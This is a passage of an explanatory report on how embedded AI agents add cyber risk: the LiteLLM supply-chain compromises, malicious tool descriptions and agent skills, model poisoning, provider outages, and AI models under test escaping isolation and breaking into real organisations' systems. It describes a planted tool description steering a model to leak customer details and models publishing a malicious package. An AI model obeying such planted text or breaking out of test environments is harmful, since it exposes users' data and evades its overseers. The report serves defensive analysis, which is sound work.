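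The evidence in favor of large vendors is strongest for the platforms that other vendors' applications connect to. Google and Salesforce found no flaw in Salesforce's platform in either breach. The attackers got in through smaller companies whose applications customers had connected to it. A small operator that moves its records to a well-defended platform still has to decide which other vendors may hold tokens that give access to those records, and the platform will accept a valid token even if it was stolen from a vendor with much weaker security.

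## What risks come from model providers and the components of agents?

An embedded agent runs on code that its vendor did not write and on a model that another company usually hosts. In 2026, attackers twice slipped credential-stealing code into a package that many AI products use. Government orders have cut customers off from models, and outsiders got into one model provider's business systems. No attacker is publicly known to have altered a commercial model to harm its users.

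### What an agent is built from

Vendors build agents largely from four kinds of components: packages, model gateways, connectors and skills. Packages are reusable code that developers download from public registries, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). A model gateway passes an agent's requests to one or more model providers and often stores the vendor's key for each provider. Connectors link the agent to tools and data. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task, such as writing work orders in a utility's format.

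Attackers can publish a malicious update to a trusted package, and many customers' systems will install it automatically. They can also publish a new package whose name is one typo away from a popular one, so that people install it by mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, many with lookalike names. A malicious update is more dangerous because it reaches developers who typed the right name.

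With agents, an attacker can also change the description of a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats this text as trusted, so a malicious description can steer it.

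Suppose the water utility's connector describes one of its tools as "look up a pump's service history". Someone who controls the connector could add a sentence to that description telling the model to include the customer's contact details in every request. The utility's code would not change, and the technician would never see the new sentence. If the connector runs on another company's server, the change could come months after the vendor approved the connector.

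An accurate description of a connector may also leave out a lot. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that connectors using the protocol declare their inputs and outputs but not everything they can do. For example, a connector that offers file search might also be able to run commands.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application use many companies' models through one interface. It can also run as a gateway. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI.

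The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the bad version, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). That exposed a credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March 2026, the attackers published two malicious versions of the package. They appear to have uploaded them directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), so a developer who inspected the project's public source code would have found nothing wrong.

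The malware looked for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, databases and other systems, and sent them to the attackers. One version ran during installation, even if nobody then used LiteLLM. That version also had a bug that made it repeatedly start copies of itself, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says the bug made the attack visible. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer.

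Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reported more than 119,000 downloads over two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's timing deserves the most weight because it removed the versions, and a longer period would also explain its higher count.

Many organisations escaped the attack because they had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had set their systems to install one specific version. LiteLLM is usually installed from PyPI about 1,700 times a minute, which would have come to roughly 258,000 installs during the attack. The 119,000 malicious downloads are about 46% of that, which suggests that a little under half of installs took the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe because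 its contents were pinned.

A vendor could also have installed LiteLLM without knowing it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version.

The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads, because one company's build system may download a package hundreds of times. CloudSEK, a security company, estimated in August that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, so it probably includes pipelines that could have received the malware as well as those that did. CloudSEK described its figures as a reconstruction of exposure and said they need independent checking.

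The best-documented victim is Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) in April that it had suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM. The hackers stole about four terabytes of data, according to court filings and the hackers' claims, as reported by The Next Web (2026). The data may include Social Security numbers and other details of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

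The damage had spread from a security scanner to a package, then to the data supplier Mercor, and then to some of the largest AI developers. No water utility, hospital or power company is among the publicly confirmed victims, but a software vendor that serves such organizations could have been in Mercor's position.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM published another malicious version on 21 October, and this time the attacker got in through a tool for running AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May, staff accidentally posted the master key for an experimental agent platform in a public repository. They noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

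The attacker used the key on 10 October and found a GitHub token inside the platform. The platform's agents needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave control of every repository. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster.

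After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which lets a project's own build system publish releases without a long-lived upload key. The feature would have made the March attack much harder, but it did not help in October because the attacker had taken control of the build system. The malicious October release also reached the container images that had been safe in March.

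Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the bad version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run. Criminals do this to use models at the victim's expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

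The October incident is better evidence than the March one that agents themselves add risk. In October, the attacker got control of the company's code because someone had given an agent platform far more access than it needed. The March incident could have happened through any widely used package, not just LiteLLM.

### Malicious skills

Skill marketplaces have had a more obvious malware problem. In early 2026, according to Bhardwaj, security researchers found that 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) on the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, were malicious. All but six came from a single campaign that installed password-stealing software. By mid-February the number of malicious skills had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to about 8%.

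A broader scan of 98,380 skills on several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The OpenClaw figures come from one poorly guarded marketplace in the middle of an attack, so they would greatly overstate the danger elsewhere. Another scan found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, but a weakness can be accidental and never be exploited.

These marketplaces mainly serve people who set up their own agents. A utility's ticketing vendor is more likely to write its own skills or adapt public ones, so an attack would depend on one of its developers choosing an unsafe one to copy. Staff who install an unapproved agent at work would face the marketplace risk directly.

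### What a software bill of materials shows

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a software product. During the March attack, an operator with a current SBOM from each vendor could have searched for the two bad versions of LiteLLM and known within minutes which vendors to call. Without these lists, it would have had to ask every vendor and wait for replies.

Two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for an AI model's training datasets, origin, licences and integrity, according to Sheh and Geappen (2025) in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*. They argue that an inventory should go further and cover everything that influences an AI system's output. For a program that summarises meetings, that includes its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves and the company that hosts its model.

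An ordinary SBOM would help the water utility with some changes to its ticketing agent and miss others.

| Change | Would an ordinary SBOM show it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new version of a package | Yes, if the vendor issues a new list |
| The vendor switches to another provider's model | Only if the vendor fills in the fields for AI models or outside services |
| The provider alters a model but keeps its name | No |
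| The vendor rewrites the agent's instructions | No |
| A connector's owner rewrites a tool description | No |
| An attacker compromises a tool that the vendor uses to build the product | Usually not |

A hosted model is hard to list usefully in a software bill of materials (SBOM) because the vendor has no copy of it. For a downloaded file, an SBOM can record a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered. A vendor that uses a model over the internet can record only the name the provider gives it, and the provider can replace the model without changing the name.

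The last row of the table describes the March attack. Trivy was part of LiteLLM's build process, not the finished package, so a list of LiteLLM's contents would not normally have included it.

A monthly SBOM could have missed the March malware, which was available for less than three hours, because a SaaS vendor may update its product several times a day. Yang and colleagues add that many AI components use irregular version labels, such as a build number or just "latest". A scanner that expects ordinary version numbers may therefore fail to recognise a vulnerable component.

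### Five risks from a model provider

A software package is one of hundreds of parts in an agent, but the model determines the agent's actions, and a utility's vendor may have only one model provider. The evidence for the five main risks varies in strength. In the table, "strong" means the problem has happened and affected customers, "moderate" means there is good test evidence or a milder real case, and "weak" means the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

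| Risk | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness shared by every product on one model | Tests of models; no publicly known attack on several products at once | Moderate |
| A silent change to the model | Weeks of poorer answers from one provider; no known security failure | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data or weights | Experiments, and a theft from a data supplier | Weak |
| An outage or withdrawal of service | Government action against one provider in 2026 | Strong |
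| A breach of the provider | Confirmed access to business systems, but no known tampering with a model | Strong for business data, weak for models |

### Shared weaknesses and concentration

If a model tends to obey a certain kind of planted text, every product built on that model starts with the same weakness. PromptArmor's tests support this, because attack success rates depended heavily on the model. Products still differ in their filters and permissions, so the same text may do more damage in one than in another. A provider can also fix a weak model for all its customers at once.

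The number of operators exposed together depends on how concentrated the market is. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published the most widely quoted estimate in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (December 2025). It put Anthropic's share of business spending on access to language models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, for a total of 88%. Two software vendors picking providers at random in those proportions would pick the same one about 28% of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²).

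These figures are a year old in a fast-changing market, and they come from a firm that has invested in the leading company. They also measure spending by all businesses. There appears to be no public count of the models used in software for utilities, hospitals or banks. A sector with one dominant software vendor could be far more concentrated than the market as a whole.

Providers also share suppliers. Sheh and Geappen cite research showing that AI developers have few alternatives to Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia relies on one manufacturer, TSMC, to make them. A failure at TSMC would slow the supply of new computers over months but would not immediately stop a utility's agent.

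### Changes that customers cannot see

A provider can update a model, its safety filters or the software that runs it without asking the vendors who use it. Most of these changes are improvements, but a vendor that tested its agent thoroughly in March may be running it on a slightly different system in June.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an accidental change in a model's behavior. Three faults in the company's infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and its own tests did not catch the problem. An agent that sorts maintenance tickets might have made more mistakes during those weeks, even if its vendor had not changed the code. There is no sign that the faults made prompt injection easier, so the case shows that silent changes happen, but not how much they matter for security.

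### Poisoned data and weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. An attacker could try to alter the weights directly or plant material in the training data so that the model behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when its input contains a particular phrase. Bhardwaj cites an October 2025 study in which poisoning 2% of an agent's recorded steps was enough for attacks to succeed 80% of the time.

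Poisoning a model is harder for a real attacker than for an experimenter, who controls the data and the training. The attacker would have to get enough material past a provider's filtering, and the effect would have to survive later rounds of training. The Mercor breach shows that criminals can get into a company that supplies training data to several leading providers, though they appear to have stolen data rather than changed it. Successful poisoning could have very wide consequences and be hard to reverse, because engineers cannot read a model's weights the way they read code. The risk deserves attention for that reason, but the evidence for it is far weaker than for the other four risks.

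### Losing access to a model

Every online service has outages, and most last hours, but a withdrawal of service can last much longer. Two withdrawals in 2026 began with decisions by the U.S. government.

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could also keep military contractors from using its models in their work for the department.

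Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final. The dispute did not end all military use of Anthropic's models. By 24 June, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had permission to keep using the company's Mythos model on classified networks, according to The Next Web (2026). The article described the government's overall position as unresolved.

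By then the government had also cut off other customers. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, and used the model to look for software vulnerabilities. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that officials then decided to stop companies and individuals from using Fable, and that Trump approved the decision. Capacity describes a narrower suspension that applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models, so the cut-off was not permanent.

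In either case, a software vendor could have lost access to its model through no fault of its own. In the Pentagon dispute, a vendor with military customers might have had to remove Claude from its product. In June, a vendor's agent could have stopped working if it ran only on Fable. The water utility in the example would go back to writing work orders by hand, which is a nuisance if staff still know how and a bigger problem if the utility has cut the jobs of the people who did it.

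### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral, founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, did the work under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

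The agents got in through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic used. Neither side has named the products. Cathedral's draft report describes access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

By Anthropic's account, its customers were only slightly affected. The systems held basic user account records and business contact details for some customers and partners, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, source code or model weights. There is no report that Cathedral entered any customer's own systems.

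The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools. The 12 hours may therefore leave out a good deal of work. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

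Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant the story. Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said managing outside software is hard for every company but that Anthropic could have done better.

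The intrusion resembles the Klue breach more than an attack on a model. A leading AI developer had the same problem as any other customer of business software, and the attackers' agents made the search faster. Anthropic had an earlier lapse in April 2026, when outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos while the company was limiting it to selected users, Fortune (2026) reported. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that they had needed only a contractor and a correctly guessed web address. There is no sign that they copied or changed the model's weights, which would be much more serious than using the model.

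### Intrusions by models under test

Providers have also harmed outside organisations by accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

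In one case, a model got into an organisation's live database. In another, a model published a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a third model scanned about 9,000 targets. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

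Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one intrusion by its model, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's model entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In every case with a published explanation, the developers were testing hacking ability, so the models were doing roughly what they had been told to do, but against the wrong targets. An ordinary embedded agent is not told to hack and usually lacks the tools for it. The most worrying detail for infrastructure operators is that two organisations did not know they had an intruder until the AI company told them. A small utility would probably not have noticed either. A provider's mistake can also enter the software supply chain and affect people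 who are not its customers, as happened with the package that reached 15 systems.

### Using more than one provider

A vendor can protect its customers against outages and withdrawals by arranging a second model provider. If, hypothetically, each provider is unavailable 1% of the time (about 88 hours a year) and their failures are independent, both would be down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

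The vendor then depends on whatever switches between the two providers, which is often a gateway. If the gateway fails 0.1% of the time, the agent will be down for nearly ten hours a year, almost all of them because of the gateway. That is still much better than 88 hours. But the gateway may also hold the keys to both providers, and attackers compromised one gateway, the LiteLLM package, twice in 2026.

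A second provider is also a second company that could leak data. If both handle the utility's tickets and are equally likely to have a breach, the chance of at least one breach roughly doubles. The vendor can avoid most of this added risk by sending data to the second provider only if the first one fails.

A backup model also makes testing cost more, because an agent that works safely on one model may not on another. If the backup is much easier to manipulate with planted text, the agent becomes more vulnerable during an outage, when staff are already busy. Having the agent run both models all the time and act only when they agree would make some attacks harder, since the planted text would have to work on both. But this would roughly double model costs, and an attack that works on one model may well work on the other.

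The utility usually has no say in any of this, and it may not know that two of its products depend on the same provider. It might buy its ticketing and billing software from different companies to spread its risk, but if both run on the same model, the provider could stop the agents in both by withdrawing that model.

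## Could a compromised agent disrupt physical services?

A compromised agent could disrupt a physical service, but there appears to be no public case of an attacker taking over an embedded agent to do so. An attacker might use an agent to command equipment directly, give wrong advice that a person follows, or disable an office system that the service can't run without. The last is the most likely because it requires no connection to the equipment. Office system failures that didn't involve agents have already disrupted fuel supplies, prescriptions and flights.

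### An agent that can command equipment

An agent can open a valve or a circuit breaker by itself only if it has a tool that sends commands to the equipment's controller, a path into the OT network, and an account that the controller accepts. The water utility's ticketing agent has none of these. An attacker who takes it over can book a crew to shut off a pump but can't do it directly.

Engineers often describe industrial networks with the six-level Purdue Model. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and the controllers that run them are at level 1. Level 2 has the screens and software for supervising one process, and level 3 has the systems for a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written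 with eight other agencies. Systems at levels 0 to 3 typically use narrower predictive models, such as one that warns of a failing generator.

That division may not last. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and it expects vendors to sell devices whose AI can change how equipment is controlled. An operator could therefore get AI at the lower levels by replacing an old controller, as the water utility got its agent through a software update. The guidance advises operators to ask vendors for the ability to turn AI features on and off, and for products that work without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

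The guidance favors designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection into the network. It tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that a process should revert to ordinary automation or manual control if its AI system fails or produces results below a set standard.

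Suppose a treatment plant ignored some of this advice and let an agent set its chlorine dose, with a controller limiting the dose to between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre. If planted text made the agent request 30, the controller would reject the request. If the controller failed too, a separate sensor could stop the dosing pump, and a small pump could not deliver that much chlorine. These safeguards work only if the agent cannot change them. They also do little against an attacker who stays within the limits, for example by holding the dose at 1 on a day when the water needs 3.

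Attackers have caused blackouts by taking over software that controls equipment. In December 2015, hackers took control of operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They did it without AI, but an attacker who compromised an agent with the same access could do the same. No U.S. utility is publicly known to let a language-model agent use such access without human approval. Ewbank warns in HSToday that a compromised agent with access to industrial controls could have physical consequences, but she cites no case.

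### An agent whose advice people follow

An attacker needs much less access to make an agent give bad advice. The agent only has to read something the attacker can alter, and its answer has to reach someone who can act on it, such as an engineer. A one-way link out of the OT network doesn't prevent this, because the engineer can still act on the advice inside the network.

The clearest U.S. example of agents in grid operations is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the West. Plant and line owners must ask CAISO before taking equipment out of service. It receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Agents now review the next day's requests overnight, answer questions about procedures,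 and watch critical outages for new problems. Open Access Technology International (OATI) supplies both the agents and the outage management software they work in, which makes them embedded agents in the strict sense.

Khuhro is an OATI executive, and his article promotes the product. He says it runs in a "live control room", but most of the work he describes is preparation for the next day. The operator's description, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, is more cautious. It calls the project a pilot and says the expected benefits depend on the prototype meeting its targets, though the description appears to predate the production system.

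CAISO's reviewers make the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation, but how much protection this gives depends on how closely they look. Khuhro says reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, which works out to roughly three and a half minutes per new request. The agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. If reviewers spend the time they save on the requests the agents flag, an attacker's best move would be to stop the agents from flagging a dangerous one. Nobody has publicly shown that this would work on CAISO's system, and each request goes through several stages of review, some of them months ahead.

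OATI hosts the models and agents in its own data centres, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. An outside model provider therefore can't cut off the service, but CAISO depends on OATI for both the agents and the software around them.

Other grid uses are less advanced or less independent. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that results they can't audit are holding back wider use. The Energy Department is funding tools to support grid operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Some people in the industry want to go further. A post on Energy Central, an industry forum, opposes proposals to give agents the same access to grid control systems as vetted staff, arguing that nobody can fully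 audit a language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. There appears to be no equally well-documented use of agents in water or pipeline operations.

### A hypothetical attack on the grid

In the grid thought experiment by Thapa and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a document that a transmission company's AI assistant reads. The document could be an engineering manual, a past ticket, a note about the grid's layout, a vendor bulletin or an internal procedure. The assistant then gives unsafe switching advice, and a tired engineer follows it, which could lead to a power cut.

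Thapa and colleagues don't specify the action, so the following details are invented. Three power lines feed a city that is using 900 megawatts. Each line normally carries 300 and can safely carry 500. Grid engineers plan for the loss of any one line, and when a storm knocks one out, the other two carry 450 each. The operators now have to prepare quickly for the possible loss of another. The assistant, relying on a doctored bulletin, warns that a breaker on the second line is about to fail and recommends opening it. Opening it would put all 900 megawatts on the last line, 80% more than it can safely carry.

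Engineers could stop the attack at several points.

| Point in the attack | What could stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the bulletin | It accepts only documents whose origin the company has verified | The attacker has compromised the real publisher |
| The assistant recommends opening the line | Power-flow software simulates the result and shows the overload | The simulation uses a false line rating from the bulletin |
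| The engineer considers the advice | A second engineer checks it against original records | The second engineer asks the same assistant |
| The engineer sends the command | The control system blocks unsafe switching | Its rules allow the action because it is safe on most days |
| The last line overloads | Operators close the second line again or reduce demand within minutes | Alarms from the storm hide the new one |

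If nobody acts in time, protective relays may disconnect the last line supplying the city before it is damaged. The city would lose power, but recovery would be much faster than if the line had been damaged.

The simulation is probably the most useful of these checks, because its results depend on physics rather than on how convincing the advice sounds. Khuhro reports that researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have designed agents that call conventional power-flow software and rerun the safety analysis on any action they recommend. Alex Anderson, who presented the work, warned that language models make up types of data and that stale data could lead to cascading failures. The simulation therefore needs line ratings and current readings from the control system, not from the assistant.

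Checks that share a source can fail together. Suppose each of the five checks in the table has a 10% chance of missing the attack. If they are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). But if the simulation and the second engineer both rely on the bulletin, they will miss the attack whenever the document check does. That leaves three independent checks, and the attack gets through once in 1,000 attempts, 100 times as often. The percentages are made up, but they illustrate why a second opinion from the same assistant adds little protection.

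Thapa and colleagues also describe how the harm might spread. The wrong action could change protection settings or assumptions about how much power to send where, which would strain neighbouring systems. Other tools might then reuse the false information and slow the recovery. However, they call the real-world evidence on such spread sparse, and their review found only 23 sources on how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new AI capabilities for attack and defence. The scenario is a good way to test a company's safeguards, but it does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

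CISA's guidance recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it, and that false alarms distract staff. The engineer in the scenario would be least able to question the assistant during a storm, when a mistake would do the most damage.

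### Losing an office system

An attack on an office system can stop a physical service if the service depends on that system or if the operator can't tell how far the attack has spread. The attacker doesn't need access to the equipment. The main protections are backups, manual procedures that staff have practised, and an OT network that can run safely by itself.

Three well-known failures show how this happens. No embedded agent played a part in any of them.

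| | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Change Healthcare, February 2024 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ransomware on office computers | Ransomware at a company that processes medical claims | A faulty update to security software |
| Main disruption | The company shut its fuel pipeline | Pharmacies and hospitals could not process claims | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed |
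| Duration | Five days until restart | About two weeks for most pharmacy services, and nine months for full claims processing | Hours to more than a week |
| Losses | A ransom of about $4.4 million, plus fuel shortages | About $3.1 billion for the parent company in 2024 | An estimated $5.4 billion for large U.S. companies |

Colonial's pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast. The ransomware attackers got in through an old remote-access account that had no second login step. Colonial shut the pipeline down on the first morning because it could not be sure that the attackers hadn't reached the systems that run it. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of gas stations ran out. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached those systems.

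An embedded agent could make that decision harder. If an agent reads OT data and also has accounts in billing, email and maintenance, an operator that discovers a compromise must rule out more connections before declaring the equipment safe. A one-way link out of the OT network would help, because the operator could show that the agent couldn't send commands in. The operator would still have to check whether staff had acted on false work orders.

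The attack on Change Healthcare shows what can happen when many operators share one vendor. The company's owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication. Pharmacies could not confirm patients' insurance, and some patients had to pay full price or go without their medication. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care and 94% reported financial harm. The attackers never touched a hospital's medical equipment. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but recovery still took months.

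How soon an office system's failure disrupts a physical service depends on how long the service can run without that system. A pharmacy may have to turn a patient away within minutes. The water utility could deliver clean water for a week without its ticketing product, with crews working from paper and phone calls, though a failing pump might go unrepaired.

The CrowdStrike failure began with a faulty update that the company sent to customers around the world, not with an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then millions of computers could not start properly, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed procedures, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion.

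A bad update to an embedded agent could also reach every customer at once, but recovery would probably be easier. CrowdStrike's software runs in the Windows kernel, so its failure crashed the whole computer. A SaaS agent runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can restore the old version centrally. But restoring the old version would not undo what the agent had already done. If it had cancelled thousands of work orders at hundreds of utilities, each utility would have to work out which cancellations were wrong.

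### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 showed how easily people can mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. A Microsoft outage on 11 November disrupted email and other office tools worldwide. Two days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours after a telecommunications problem disrupted radio and radar information. Airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day (Edwards, 2026, *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*). JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems that month.

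Officials found no common cause for these outages and no evidence of a cyberattack. The administration said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The FAA traced its failure to a network problem, and officials pointed to routine maintenance. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase also said their outages were not cyberattacks. The one real attack in the same period, on an unclassified CIA system, probably made the rumours more believable.

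These statements came within days of the outages, so later investigations could still reach different conclusions. But they fit the usual pattern. Whittaker (2026), who has reported on cybersecurity for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that when people ask whether a big outage is an attack, the answer is almost always no.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding new software flaws and that organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. A hurried fix can itself cause an outage. Such an outage would be a harm from AI, but it could happen without an embedded agent or an attacker.

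Investigators could also miss an agent's role in an incident. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. If planted text led an agent to give bad advice, the control system's log would show only that an engineer opened a breaker, and investigators might blame human error. So the lack of public cases is weaker evidence against harm from bad advice than against harm from direct control, where the log would show that the agent's own account sent the command. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would give investigators a way to tell an agent's bad advice from an engineer's own error.

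## How much do agents add to ordinary cyber risk?

Nobody has measured how much embedded agents add to ordinary cyber risk. The clearest increase so far comes from agents that attackers run themselves. In the autumn of 2026, criminals and state-backed groups used such agents against U.S. government and infrastructure networks. The attackers relied mostly on weaknesses that were common long before AI, such as exposed systems and forgotten keys.

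### New exposure or old weaknesses

One view is that an agent exposes its owner in ways that other software does not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that agents can have overly broad access to systems and data, behave unpredictably and act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The EchoLeak and ForcedLeak flaws support this view, because the text planted in an email or a web form would have done nothing without an agent to read it.

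The opposing view is that most losses still come from exposed systems, weak authentication, excess permissions and late patches. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 breach report, which found that attackers most often got in by abusing credentials or exploiting software flaws, and that exploitation of flaws had risen by 34%. On this view, a utility with an old remote-access server that lacks multi-factor authentication should fix that before addressing the risks of its ticketing agent. Verizon's figures show how much risk existed without agents, but they are too old to show how much agents add now.

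CISA and the NCSC have made both arguments. They helped write the May 2026 guidance on the dangers of deploying agents, and in November both said that attackers' agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses. These statements are compatible because the first is about agents that organizations deploy and the second is about agents that attackers use. Attackers' reliance on old techniques doesn't show that the agent in a ticketing product is safe.

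The two views also overlap. Excess permissions are an old problem, and they determined how much damage an attacker could do through ServiceNow's agents. An organisation that removes them reduces both its ordinary cyber risk and the risk that agents add.

### Agentic offensive frameworks

CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for a toolkit in which AI agents automate stages of a cyberattack. The person running it types a goal, such as getting into a company's cloud accounts. The agents plan the steps, run scanning tools, test logins, attempt to exploit known flaws, read the results and choose what to try next.

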